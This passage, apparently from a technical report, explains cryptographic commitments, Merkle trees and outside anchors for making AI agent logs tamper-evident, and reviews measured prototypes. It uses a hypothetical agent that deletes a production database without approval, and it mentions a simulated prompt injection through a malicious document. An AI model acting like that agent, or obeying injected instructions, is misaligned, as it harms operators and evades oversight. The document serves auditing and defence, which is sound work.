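Hiding remains perfect, and the hash needs no salt because nobody sees m while the node is closed. But binding now requires both collision resistance and the hardness of discrete logarithms, because a developer who opens one commitment to two texts has found either a collision (if both texts give the same m) or log_g h (if they don't). Halevi and Micali's scheme needs only collision resistance, so it suits private prose better, though its commitments are larger.

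Hashing also destroys arithmetic meaning, since the sum of two digests is not the digest of anything useful. Numeric fields such as spending in cents, token counts and timestamps in milliseconds are far smaller than q, so the harness can commit to them directly, but it must use a separate commitment for each field.

Equality tests still work on hashed values. Pedersen showed that a committer can prove two commitments contain the same value by revealing only the difference between their blinding values, r − r′. The verifier divides one commitment by the other and checks that the result is h^(r−r′). In the deleted-database example, nodes 3 and 6 both contain the access token. If the harness commits to the token separately in each node, the developer can prove that the agent used the credential from that configuration file without revealing the credential.

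### Adding up hidden amounts

Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their messages:

C₁ × C₂ = g^(m₁+m₂) h^(r₁+r₂).

Suppose an agent makes three paid tool calls, and the harness commits to each cost in the toy group.

| Tool call | Cost | Blinding value | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 2 |

The auditor sees only the commitments and multiplies them to get 12 × 3 × 9 = 324, which is 2 modulo 23. The developer then reveals the total cost, 9, and the total of the blinding values, 10. The auditor checks that g^9 h^10 = 6 × 8 = 48, which is also 2 modulo 23. This reveals nothing about the individual costs beyond their sum. But overlapping totals can expose an individual cost. For example, anyone who knows the totals for Monday to Thursday and for Monday to Friday can subtract to get Friday's cost.

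Because exponents wrap around at q, a developer can cheat by committing to q − 100, which behaves like −100 and cancels out $100 of real spending. Preventing this requires a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that a committed number lies between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1 for some chosen n.

Range proofs also let the developer keep the total private. To show that total spending T stayed within a public cap B:

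1. The developer proves that each committed amount lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. Even a million such amounts add up to less than 2⁵², so the total cannot wrap around.
2. The auditor multiplies the commitments to get C, a commitment to T.
3. The auditor computes g^B / C, which is a commitment to the unspent budget, B − T.
4. The developer proves that the unspent budget lies between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1.

If the agent had overspent, B − T would be negative and wrap around to a number close to q, far outside the permitted range. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) uses the same subtraction to let a trading agent prove that a client's order is within a limit without revealing the amount.

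Committed timestamps can also be subtracted. Condrey's system, which proves without revealing the keystrokes that a human typed a document, divides one timestamp's commitment by another's to get a commitment to the time between them. If node 5 had recorded an approval, the developer could add a range proof to show that, according to the harness's clock, the approval came before the deletion, without revealing when either took place.

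### How a range proof works

In the simplest range proof, the developer writes the amount in binary and commits to each bit. The developer chooses the blinding values so that the bit commitments, each raised to the matching power of two, multiply to the original commitment.

The developer must then prove that each bit commitment D contains 0 or 1. If D contains 0, then D = h^s, where s is its blinding value. If D contains 1, then D/g = h^s. So the developer must show that it knows the base-h logarithm of either D or D/g, without revealing which.

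Schnorr's protocol, a standard building block, proves knowledge of one logarithm s, where Y = h^s:

1. The prover picks a random w and sends A = h^w.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge e.
3. The prover answers z = w + es (mod q).
4. The verifier checks that h^z = A × Y^e.

A prover who doesn't know s can pass by guessing the challenge correctly. It picks e and z first, computes A = h^z / Y^e, and passes if the verifier then sends that e. There are about 2²⁵⁶ possible challenges, so the guess will almost certainly be wrong.

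To prove that it knows the logarithm of D or D/g, the prover runs the protocol for both at once and may split the verifier's challenge e into two parts that add up to e. It can fix one part in advance and fake the corresponding run. The other part then depends on e, so the prover can answer it only if it knows the corresponding logarithm. A faked run looks the same as an honest one, so the verifier cannot tell whether the bit is 0 or 1. In practice, the developer computes the challenge as a hash of the statement and the first messages, so it needs no live verifier and can publish the proof with the log.

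A 64-bit proof of this kind takes about 10 kilobytes. Bulletproofs, the method that Gopalakrishna and Condrey use, shortens it to 672 bytes, and doubling the number of bits adds 64 bytes.

Tari Labs, in its explanation of Bulletproofs, traces the saving to an argument about vector Pedersen commitments, which hold several numbers in one element:

C = g₁^m₁ × g₂^m₂ × ... × g_k^m_k × h^r.

The generators for a vector commitment must be chosen so that nobody knows how they are related, which can be done by hashing a different phrase to produce each one. Multiplying two vector commitments gives a commitment to the field-by-field sums of their values, so one 32-byte value per tool call could track cost, input tokens and output tokens together. The developer has to supply a further proof to open just one field, so vector commitments suit fields that the developer expects to open together or only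 add up.

Developers can also prove statements about messages committed with SHA-256, but the proof has to reproduce the hash calculation as a system of equations. Condrey estimates that this takes about 25,000 constraints per hash.

A range proof applies only to the committed numbers and, as Gopalakrishna emphasizes, cannot show that they match the system of record. The proof still passes if the harness records a $900 charge as $9, and any charge the harness never records is missing from the total. Gopalakrishna prefers to create the proof next to the system of record and have that system sign the commitment. The auditor must then trust the payment system but need not trust the agent or its harness.

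### What a quantum computer would break

Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, computes discrete logarithms efficiently on a sufficiently large quantum computer. One run on g and h gives x, after which a laptop can compute the trapdoor formula. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an on-setup attack, in which a single quantum computation on fixed public parameters creates a backdoor that anyone can reuse without a quantum computer. The attack would affect every developer who uses the same g and h.

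A Pedersen commitment would still hide its message from an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms. Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates (2026), in *Proof in a Bottle*, point out that such an attacker learns only y = log_g C = m + xr. This is one equation in two unknowns, m and r, and every possible message satisfies it for some r. The closed nodes would stay private, but openings would no longer be evidence of what was committed.

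An outsider could forge an opening too. After finding y with a second run of Shor's algorithm, they could choose any m′ and compute r′ = (y − m′)/x without seeing the true opening. An opponent in a lawsuit could therefore produce a false cost record that passes the check, and no one could tell from the commitment which version was genuine.

Estimates of the quantum computer this requires have fallen quickly. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an assessment of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, Webber and colleagues calculated in 2022 that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve within an hour would take about 317 million physical qubits. Babbush and colleagues now estimate that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could do it in 18 to 23 minutes. For safety, they withheld their circuits and published a SHA-256 hash of each one, with a zero-knowledge proof that the circuit has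 the stated size and works on random tests.

Other designs need fewer qubits but make stronger assumptions about hardware. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates 29,588 qubits and 62 minutes for a superconducting design that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. The design would have to suppress those errors for far longer than any experiment has achieved. IonQ, which builds trapped-ion computers, estimates 20,000 qubits and just under 26 days. An attacker who wants to reopen old commitments can wait 26 days, so the slower machines are just as dangerous for agent logs.

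The algorithm is also still improving. Babbush and colleagues' circuits use 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that dominate the running time. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (November 2026) cites a design with 25 to 28 million.

No existing machine is close to running Babbush and colleagues' circuits, which need at least 1,200 logical qubits. *Quantum Horizon*, written in June 2026, puts the largest devices of this kind at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and the record for error-corrected logical qubits at 96.

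Binding could also fail without a quantum computer. The unnamed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may be in elliptic-curve cryptography. If they come from a faster way to compute discrete logarithms on the P-256 curve, Pedersen commitments on that curve are no longer safely binding, but the commitments are unaffected if the weaknesses are specific to ECDSA signatures. Until the details are public, a developer starting a new log has good reason not to rely on Pedersen commitments alone.

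A draft that the US standards agency NIST published in November 2024 would disallow elliptic-curve signatures and key exchange after 2035. In March 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to move their highest-priority systems off elliptic-curve cryptography by 2031 and everything else by 2035. These deadlines do little for old commitments, because a developer can replace a signing key but not a commitment it has already published, and a court might ask the developer to open that commitment in 2040.

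### Keeping old commitments binding

Before the assumption fails, the developer has to publish something other than C that determines m. Timestamping C is not enough, however secure the timestamp is, because C is consistent with every message.

Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates propose that the committer also record a salted hash of the committed value in a public ledger, alongside the Pedersen commitments. An opening must then match both. Someone who knows x can still find an r′ for a false m′, but matching the hash requires finding a second preimage, which is infeasible even with a quantum computer. The ledger must move to post-quantum signatures before quantum computers can forge its current ones, or an attacker could replace the recorded hash.

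In an agent log, the hash limits the developer to one amount but doesn't guarantee that it is the amount in the earlier range proofs. A dishonest developer could put $5 in the Pedersen commitment and $7 in the hash. Range proofs made today would be about the $5. The developer could not open the node yet, because it could not compute an opening that matched both values, but once discrete logarithms became easy it could open the node as $7. An auditor can reduce this risk by opening a random sample of nodes soon after the developer commits.

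The hash also weakens hiding, since an outsider with unlimited computing power could use it to rule out some messages. Using Halevi and Micali's scheme for the second commitment would keep hiding statistical but take more space.

*Switch Commitments* (Ruffing and Malavolta, 2017) describes another remedy, designed for cryptocurrencies. The committer publishes a second element, J^r, where J is a third generator. J^r determines r, and C and r together determine m, so the pair is binding even against unlimited computing power. Verifiers ignore J^r until they doubt the discrete logarithm assumption, and then require it. But a quantum computer could compute r from J^r and use it to uncover m. For a log with closed nodes that must stay private, this quantum weakness would be worse than the one J^r removes.

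The cryptocurrency Grin uses a version that avoids publishing J^r. As Grin's *Introduction to Switch Commitments* explains, the software draws a random r′ and computes the blinding value as

r = r′ + H(g^m h^r′, J^r′) (mod q).

It then publishes only C = g^m h^r. A log could use the same construction by requiring the developer to reveal m and r′. Someone who knows x can still work out which r a false message would need, but finding an r′ that produces that r would require an infeasible search through hash outputs. The commitment stays the same size. Unlimited computing power could again rule out some messages, so the result is not strictly "perfectly hiding", as Grin describes it, but the ability to compute discrete logarithms would not be enough to rule them out.

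Grin's developers reason that a currency needs binding only at the moment of a transaction but needs privacy forever. An agent log needs binding for longer, because the developer may open a node years after committing to it.

Neither hash-based remedy protects totals, because hashes of individual costs cannot be combined into a hash of their sum. Once discrete logarithms are easy to compute, revealing the sum of the blinding values no longer proves anything about the sum of the costs, and anyone who knows x can forge new range proofs. A range proof that the developer anchored before then remains good evidence, so the developer should make and anchor the proofs it expects to need as it goes along, such as a monthly proof that spending stayed under the cap.

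### Choosing a scheme for each field

Salted hashes suit most of a trace, including reasoning text, commands and approvals, because nobody needs to add these up. Pedersen commitments, preferably combined with one of the hash-based safeguards, are worth the extra assumption when the developer may have to prove something about an amount, count or time without opening the commitment.

| Property | Salted SHA-256 | Pedersen commitment on a 256-bit curve |
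|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Collision resistance for binding; random oracle or similar for hiding | Discrete logarithms for binding; none for hiding |
| Setup | Agree on the hash function and salt length | Generate g and h so that nobody knows log_g h |
| Hiding | Computational | Perfect, if blinding values are random and independent |
| Binding | Computational | Computational; fails for anyone who knows log_g h |
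| Message type | Byte string of any practical length | Number below q; longer text must be hashed first |
| Size of commitment | 32 bytes | 32 or 33 bytes |
| Secret value to keep | 32-byte salt | 32-byte blinding value |
| Provable statements without opening | Possible, but costly | Equality, sums, differences and ranges |
| Effect of a large quantum computer | Smaller security margin | Hiding survives; binding fails |

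## Chains, trees and outside anchors

Eight separate commitments fix the text of eight nodes, but not their order or number. If the developer leaves out node 4 and presents the other seven as the whole trace, every check still passes. Hashing the commitments together fixes the order and number too. It also produces a single short value, which is easier to place with outsiders than a commitment for every step.

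### Hash chains

Let C₁ to C₈ be salted commitments to the eight nodes of the deleted-database trace. A hash chain starts from a fixed public value Y₀ and adds one commitment at a time:

Yᵢ = H(Yᵢ₋₁ || Cᵢ).

The final value, Y₈, depends on every commitment and on their order. Suppose an auditor has a copy of Y₈ and the developer later changes node 5 from "none" to "approved". C₅ changes, so Y₅ and every later value change, and the auditor's recalculation no longer matches the copy. Deleting, inserting or swapping nodes has the same effect. The developer would have to break the hash function to find a different list of commitments that leads to the same Y₈.

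A chain protects much less if no outside party keeps Y₈. In many logs, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and a checker only compares these links. An edit to node 5 then conflicts with the link in node 6. But no later entry contains a hash of node 8, so the developer can rewrite the agent's final report and every link will still match. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder with a chain alone, it missed edits only to the last event. The developer can also cut nodes 6 to 8 off the end, and the remaining five will still form a valid chain, with no record that the agent deleted anything.

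Chains also make selective opening inefficient. To check node 4 against Y₈, the auditor needs Y₃ and all the commitments from C₅ to C₈. Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving a random event in a chain of 80 million takes 40 million hashes on average. Their tree-based log needed 3,100 bytes for such a proof.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give precise rules for a system that publicly logs the certificates websites use to identify themselves. Under their rules, each leaf is Lᵢ = H(0 || Cᵢ) and each internal hash is H(1 || left || right), where 0 and 1 are one-byte labels. For the eight nodes this gives:

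```
                 root
              /        \
          T₁₄            T₅₈
         /   \          /   \
      T₁₂    T₃₄     T₅₆    T₇₈
      / \    / \     / \    / \
     L₁ L₂  L₃ L₄   L₅ L₆  L₇ L₈
```

To open node 4 for an auditor who has the root:

1. The developer hands over the text m₄, the salt r₄ and three sibling hashes, L₃, T₁₂ and T₅₈. At 32 bytes each, this inclusion proof takes 96 bytes.
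2. The auditor computes C₄ = H(r₄ || m₄) and L₄ = H(0 || C₄).
3. The auditor combines L₃ with L₄ to get T₃₄, then T₁₂ with T₃₄ to get T₁₄, then T₁₄ with T₅₈.
4. The auditor compares the result with the root.

Each doubling of the trace adds one hash to the proof. A million nodes fit in a tree with 2²⁰ leaves, so a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The equivalent proof in a chain would average about 16 megabytes. One proof can also cover several nodes. Opening nodes 4, 5 and 6 together still takes three hashes (L₃, T₁₂ and T₇₈).

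The proof also shows that node 4 is the fourth leaf, provided that the developer published the number of leaves with the root.

Opening node 6 gives the auditor L₅, a hash computed from the closed approval field, but the salt in C₅ prevents the auditor from guessing the field's value and checking the guess against L₅. Bindschaedler and colleagues' records contain an unsalted hash of each event's plaintext, so someone with a record can check guesses about a predictable event unless its text includes something random.

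An auditor may want to find every destructive command in a trace without knowing where to look. Crosby and Wallach's method marks each leaf as, say, destructive or harmless, and marks an internal hash as destructive if either of its children is. Each parent's hash covers its children's marks. If only node 6 is destructive, the developer opens it and supplies L₅, T₇₈ and T₁₄ with their "harmless" marks. The auditor then knows that the log contains no other node marked destructive. The search will miss a deletion that the harness marked as harmless, and the marks reveal a little about the unopened nodes.

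### Consistency proofs

A growing log has a new root after every addition. Suppose the developer publishes R₆ after node 6 and R₈ after node 8. A consistency proof shows that the later log only added to the earlier one. The two roots are:

R₆ = H(1 || T₁₄ || T₅₆)

R₈ = H(1 || T₁₄ || H(1 || T₅₆ || T₇₈))

The developer supplies T₁₄, T₅₆ and T₇₈, and the auditor recomputes both roots. T₁₄ and T₅₆ fix the first six nodes, so if both roots match, those nodes are the same in both logs. If the developer had changed node 5 in between, it would have to find a hash collision to produce a valid proof. The auditor learns nothing about the nodes' contents. For a million nodes, Laurie and colleagues' construction needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, while a chain would require every commitment added since the earlier root.

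These proofs work only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a logger is free to tamper with the events under a root if it knows that nobody will ever check that root. They therefore require every root to have some chance of being audited, though the audits can be random.

### Two mistakes in building trees

The labels 0 and 1 prevent the developer from passing off a leaf as an internal hash. Suppose a harness omits them and uses the commitments themselves as leaves. A leaf is then H(r || m) and an internal hash is H(left || right). Suppose also that one node should contain only the 32-byte digest of a file, which looks random. A dishonest developer writes a fake approval, computes a commitment F to it, and puts F in the node instead of the digest. The leaf is H(r || F), which the developer can present in two ways:

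- as a leaf, with salt r and the "digest" F as its message
- as an internal hash with children r and F, so that F becomes a leaf and the developer can open it as the approval.

Both versions lead to the same root. With labels, the developer would have to find a collision to make one hash serve both purposes. The auditor could also catch this trick by checking the proof's length, because the second version needs an extra sibling hash.

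Bitcoin's original tree has no such labels. A 2025 workshop paper, *Revisiting Bitcoin's Merkle Tree Security*, shows how an attacker could forge proofs of non-existent Bitcoin transactions and use them to remove everyone's voting power from Core Chain, another blockchain. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* notes that newer trees in Bitcoin hash different parts slightly differently, which reduces the risk of confusing one part with another.

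The second mistake is to duplicate the last hash when the number of leaves is odd, as Bitcoin's software does to complete a pair. The lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] therefore have the same root, as Voight (2012) explained in *Full Disclosure*. If a, b and c were an agent's payments, the developer could use that root to claim that the agent made the last payment either once or twice.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype also duplicates the last leaf when the number of leaves is not a power of two. Its events have sequence numbers, so a verifier who checks them would notice a repeat. Laurie and colleagues avoid the problem by not duplicating leaves. The number of leaves determines their tree's shape, and in a tree of seven leaves, the last leaf joins one level higher.

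### Branching and multi-agent traces

Agents may run several tools at once, return to an earlier step or hand work to other agents. A chain records the order of these steps but not their dependencies. To record those too, the harness can include the parents' commitments in each node before committing to it:

C₆ = H(r₆ || delete command || C₃ || C₄ || C₅).

C₆ now fixes nodes 3, 4 and 5, and through them nodes 1 and 2. C₈ fixes the whole trace. The links cannot form a loop, because the harness needs the parents' commitments before it can compute the child's. Each link therefore also shows that the developer fixed the parent's text before the child's.

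Links alone do not protect abandoned work. If the agent drafts a second plan and drops it, no later node depends on the draft, so the developer could leave it out unnoticed. A Merkle tree over all the nodes would cover the draft too.

*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines hash links and Merkle trees for chatbot conversations. Each question-and-answer pair contains the hash of its parent, and regenerating an answer creates a new branch. One Merkle tree covers the ends of all the branches in a conversation, and another covers all the conversations in a user's account. Deleting a conversation replaces its root with one that marks the deletion and still commits to the earlier state.

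When one agent delegates work to another, Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder puts the hash of the request in the second agent's log. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a two-way version, in which each machine writes the other's latest chain value into its own log. If different companies run the two agents, neither can then rewrite its earlier history without contradicting the other's log.

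An auditor can follow the links to decide what to open. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to check which neural network produced an output. The server commits to all the network's internal values, and the client opens random paths from output to input, checking each value against its parents. Checking single values at random worked poorly, because the values from a substituted model typically differed only in late layers. An auditor investigating the deleted database could similarly start at node 6 and work back through nodes 4, 3, 2 and 1. But unlike a neuron's value, which its parents determine exactly, what the model wrote at node 4 is not determined by its parents, so the auditor can only judge whether the steps make sense together.

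### What closed nodes still reveal

A salted commitment hides a node's text and length, but the published tree size still reveals the number of steps. Opening node 6 also reveals that it had three parents, and anyone with the full list of commitments can identify them. If the developer published all the links, outsiders could see every retry and delegation.

Timing can be just as revealing. If the developer sends out a new root after every step, a long pause before a tool call may mean that the agent was waiting for a human. A competitor could also see how heavily a customer uses the agent. If the developer stores encrypted copies of the nodes with the log, their sizes show roughly how long each text is. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of events but leave tool names and timestamps readable. In the example, anyone with these records could see that the agent read a file and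 then called a deletion tool.

Padding hides some of this information. The developer could add dummy leaves until every trace has 1,024. For the eight-node trace, this adds 1,016 dummies and about 33 kilobytes of commitments, and the inclusion proof grows from 96 to 320 bytes. Padding only to the next power of two always less than doubles the number of leaves, but it reveals the trace's approximate size. Padding encrypted texts to a few standard lengths similarly takes extra storage. To hide timing, the developer can publish a root every minute whether or not the agent has done anything, but it may then take up to a minute for outsiders to get a root that covers a new node.

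Dummies also let a developer cheat. If a dummy is just 32 random bytes, nobody can open it, so a developer who wants to hide node 4 can claim its leaf was a dummy. Each dummy should be a salted commitment to a fixed word such as "padding", so the developer can prove which leaves are dummies if a court asks.

### Logs on compromised machines

Schneier and Kelsey considered a machine that contacts a trusted server only occasionally. An attacker may take over the machine at some time t, and the aim is to protect the entries from before t. The machine and the server start with a shared secret key A₀. Leaving out some details, the machine handles each entry j, with encrypted content Eⱼ, as follows:

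1. It extends a hash chain: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ || Eⱼ).
2. It computes a tag Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short check value that only someone with the key can produce.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

An attacker who arrives after entry 1,000 finds the key A₁₀₀₁ but cannot run the hash function backwards to get A₁₀₀₀, and so cannot produce a valid tag for any altered earlier entry. The server can recompute every key from A₀. The encryption keys also come from the Aⱼ, so the attacker cannot read the earlier entries either. Bellare and Yee formally defined this kind of protection, which they called forward integrity, meaning that stealing the current key must not help an attacker forge earlier entries.

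Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008) identifies two weaknesses in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme that also affect Bellare and Yee's. The first is truncation, in which an attacker deletes the last 50 of 1,000 entries, which probably record the break-in, and leaves 950 with valid tags. The attacker cannot forge a new entry 951, but the server has no expected entry count, so it cannot distinguish the shortened log from that of a machine that had nothing more to record.

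The second weakness affects readers who ask the server to check only the latest chain value and tag. The attacker can rewrite older entries, rebuild the chain and use the stolen key to give the newest entry a valid tag. The server detects the forgery only when it receives the whole log and checks every tag.

Ma and Tsudik's remedy is a single tag that combines all the entries so far. The machine overwrites this tag each time it adds an entry. To cut the log back to 950 entries, the attacker would need the combined tag from when the log had 950 entries, which no longer exists.

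A single combined tag shows that something in the log is wrong but not where. Nitro, the system presented in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025), therefore saves the tag from time to time. It encrypts the saved copies because an attacker could otherwise restore an old one and delete every entry logged after it. It also computes tags as events happen, since an attacker can alter any entry still waiting in a queue for its tag.

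Zhao and colleagues define security as a game. The attacker learns the current key and state after q entries, and wins by producing a log that passes the check without beginning with the same q entries in the same order. If a scheme makes winning infeasible, a compromise at time t has these effects:

| Part of the log | What the attacker can do after time t |
|---|---|
| Entries tagged before t | Delete or change them, but the check will then fail |
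| Entries still waiting for a tag at t | Change or drop them undetected |
| Entries written after t | Write anything |
| Text encrypted before t | Nothing, if the machine erased the old keys and kept no readable copy |

The scheme assumes that the machine was not compromised before time t. A developer who wants to falsify its own log can keep a copy of the initial key A₀ and recompute every tag, so the machine is effectively compromised from the start (t = 0).

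Crosby and Wallach's history tree never relies on the logger being honest. The logger must supply inclusion and consistency proofs to auditors who have kept its earlier roots, and at least one auditor must be honest.

### Why a root needs an outside holder

Suppose that after the deletion the developer rewrites node 4, draws new salts and builds a new tree. The developer then gives the auditor the new root and valid inclusion proofs, and every check passes. A laptop can rebuild even a million-node tree in seconds. A signature doesn't help, because the developer can sign the new root as easily as the old one. A root that only the developer has kept therefore can't show whether the developer has altered the trace. As Brömme notes, the same is true of an append-only log within the operator's own systems.

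An anchor is a copy of the root kept by an outsider. It makes later changes to the nodes under that root detectable, but it doesn't protect nodes added afterward. With hourly anchors, the developer may have almost an hour after an accident to rewrite the latest nodes. The developer could also delay an anchor on purpose, so Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that someone outside watch for late ones.

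A developer can also equivocate. Before anchoring anything, it could prepare two logs that are identical up to node 4, with "none" in node 5 of one log and "approved" in the other, and send one root to the operator and the other to a regulator. Both logs are internally valid, so neither recipient can detect the deception alone. If they compare roots, the developer cannot produce a consistency proof between the two, and its signatures on both roots are evidence of cheating. Crosby and Wallach propose that recipients pass roots on to one another, or that the logger publish each root where everyone sees the same one.

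### Comparing anchors

The main types of anchor differ in whom an auditor must trust, how long they take and how well they prevent equivocation.

| Anchor | Whom the auditor must trust | Typical delay | Protection against equivocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty's signature | The counterparty not to collude with the developer | One network round trip | Only if recipients compare roots |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's key and clock | Seconds | None |
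| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Seconds to a day, depending on the log | Good, if someone monitors the log |
| Public blockchain | The computers that jointly maintain the chain | Minutes to about an hour until the entry is final | Good, if the developer names its account in advance |

Counterparty signatures work well when the user and the developer are the likely opponents. In Xing and colleagues' system, the user and the server both sign every account root, and the user's devices exchange roots to detect a server that shows them different histories. A regulator has less reason to trust this arrangement, because a developer and an operator who both want to hide an accident can sign a new root together and backdate it.

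A timestamp authority signs a root together with the current time, usually without checking what the root covers. A developer could therefore have both versions of node 5 timestamped and later show only the convenient one. The authority could also backdate a root. Crosby and Wallach describe a timestamping service that publishes a root for each round in a newspaper to prevent backdating.

A transparency log is a public Merkle tree to which many organizations add entries. Laurie and colleagues warn that such a log can show different versions to different clients, so their protocol has to treat each log as a trusted third party. Witnesses reduce the need for this trust. Each witness remembers the last root it signed and requires a consistency proof before signing the next. If auditors accept only roots signed by k of n witnesses, they can accept two conflicting roots only if at least 2k − n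 witnesses sign both. With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, at least four would have to be dishonest. The developer can still add two conflicting trace roots to the log, but anyone who monitors the entries under the developer's name will see both.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is the only anchor that works without the parties agreeing on an intermediary in advance. They estimate that anchoring costs a few dollars per 100,000 events on a cheap network. However, an auditor must know which account belongs to the developer, and in their design the operator itself announces this. A developer could run two accounts, anchor a different log under each and reveal only one after an accident. The parties therefore need to agree on the account beforehand. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' rule, the first anchor from that account for each batch of events then counts,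 and any later conflicting anchor is evidence of misconduct.

Developers can combine these methods. Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact steps immediately and routine ones in batches. For a delete command, the harness could even refuse to run it until an outside party has acknowledged a root covering nodes 1 to 6. The developer could then no longer rewrite the reasoning or add the missing approval after seeing the damage, but each risky command would take one network round trip longer.

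## Measured prototypes of committed agent logs

Several research groups have built and measured committed agent logs. Recording a step takes from a few hundredths of a millisecond to a few milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model. Privacy is weaker because most of the prototypes store plain digests, which let outsiders confirm guesses about what was logged. The reported detection rates of 100% are also less informative than they look.

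### What each prototype records

Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder is about 1,500 lines of Python that intercept an agent's tool calls. Each event has eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the guardrails that evaluated it
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the documents and environment behind it
- the versions of the code involved
- the agent that delegated the task, if any.

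In the deleted-database example, one event would cover nodes 5, 6 and 7 and include a label showing whether the command ran in staging or production. The harness would have to get this label from the database itself, because a label copied from the agent's plan would repeat the agent's mistake. Node 4 would be missing because the recorder excludes raw reasoning, given the stability, privacy and contractual concerns described earlier.

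Fixed fields make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated a prompt injection, in which an agent reads a document containing malicious instructions. A text search of the plain log for guardrail checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the structured fields returned just the relevant one. But the researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and the fields would help just as much without hashing.

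VCT, Xing and colleagues' system for branching chatbot conversations, records the text itself. Each node contains a question, the answer, the model settings, details of any files, a timestamp and the hash of the parent node. The user and the server both sign the root for the whole account. VCT records an exchange only after the server returns an answer, so it does not record failed requests. An agent log built this way would omit failed tool calls, which are often the calls an investigator needs.

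*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposed auditing reasoning text by splitting it into a graph and giving each auditor only a few pieces. A fuller design, also called *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), encrypts each node under its own key, stores the encrypted nodes on a public file network and puts a Merkle root on a blockchain. The graph has five levels, from the overall goal down to single calculations and tool calls.

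A language model splits the text and infers the links, so its errors become part of the committed record. The developer should also commit to the original text. Auditors also receive the keys to a node's immediate parents, for context. In the deleted-database example, an auditor assigned to the delete command could read node 3, including the access token.

MemMark, by Zhang and colleagues, covers what an agent writes to its long-term memory. An agent often has several equally good ways to store a fact, such as updating one note or another, or choosing between two wordings. MemMark uses a secret key to make these choices, so that together the choices encode a 40-bit identifier for the agent's owner. It also commits to each choice and stores in the memory record the data needed to check it. The owner can then prove where the memories came from even if every external log is lost.

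*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents an open-source Python library that records a model's training runs, evaluations, deployments and requests in one hash-chained file. Managers can add approvals, waivers and attestations from the command line, each with a name, a reason and a scope. After the database deletion, such a log could show who had allowed the agent to run without human sign-off. The library demonstrates that this kind of logging can be added to existing software with few code changes.

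### Time per step

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations of their recorder, each adding one layer to the one before. They generated synthetic runs of up to 10,000 tool calls and repeated each measurement 30 times with different random seeds, on a single Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. These are the results for 10,000 calls:

| Configuration | What it adds | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
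|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Schema | Eight fields in a fixed binary encoding | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| Chain | SHA-256 hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| Merkle | A tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Full | A signed blockchain transaction for every tree | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

The full system takes a total of 48 µs and 512 bytes per event, though the paper describes these figures as what the system adds. It adds about 27 µs and 240 bytes compared with plain logging, and about 42 µs and 36 bytes compared with the Schema configuration, which has the same fields but no hashes. SHA-256 takes about a microsecond to hash 500 bytes on a modern computer, so most of the 42 µs probably comes from the surrounding Python code.

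The median also does not reflect the slowest step. Every hundredth event closes a batch, and the recorder then takes about 30 ms to build a tree and sign a transaction. This raises the average to roughly 350 µs per event. Recording 10,000 tool calls would take about three and a half seconds, which is very little for an agent that works for hours. This estimate excludes the time to send transactions over the network.

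The researchers also replayed five real traces from SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix bugs in software projects. The full system added about 14 µs to a baseline of 2.4 µs. But the five traces contained only 38 events in total, all shell commands, file edits or file reads, with no approvals or delegations. The replay therefore supports the timing of individual events but does not test the long, complicated runs that the recorder is meant for.

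Xing and colleagues' measurements give a better idea of how much time long text takes to process. They ran a Python prototype on a laptop processor and repeated each test 50 times, excluding model, network and disk time. With almost nothing stored, adding an exchange and having both parties sign the new root took about 0.3 ms. With 100 conversations stored, it took about 7 ms, because the prototype recomputes much more than it needs to. The design requires new hashes only along the path from the changed leaf to the root.

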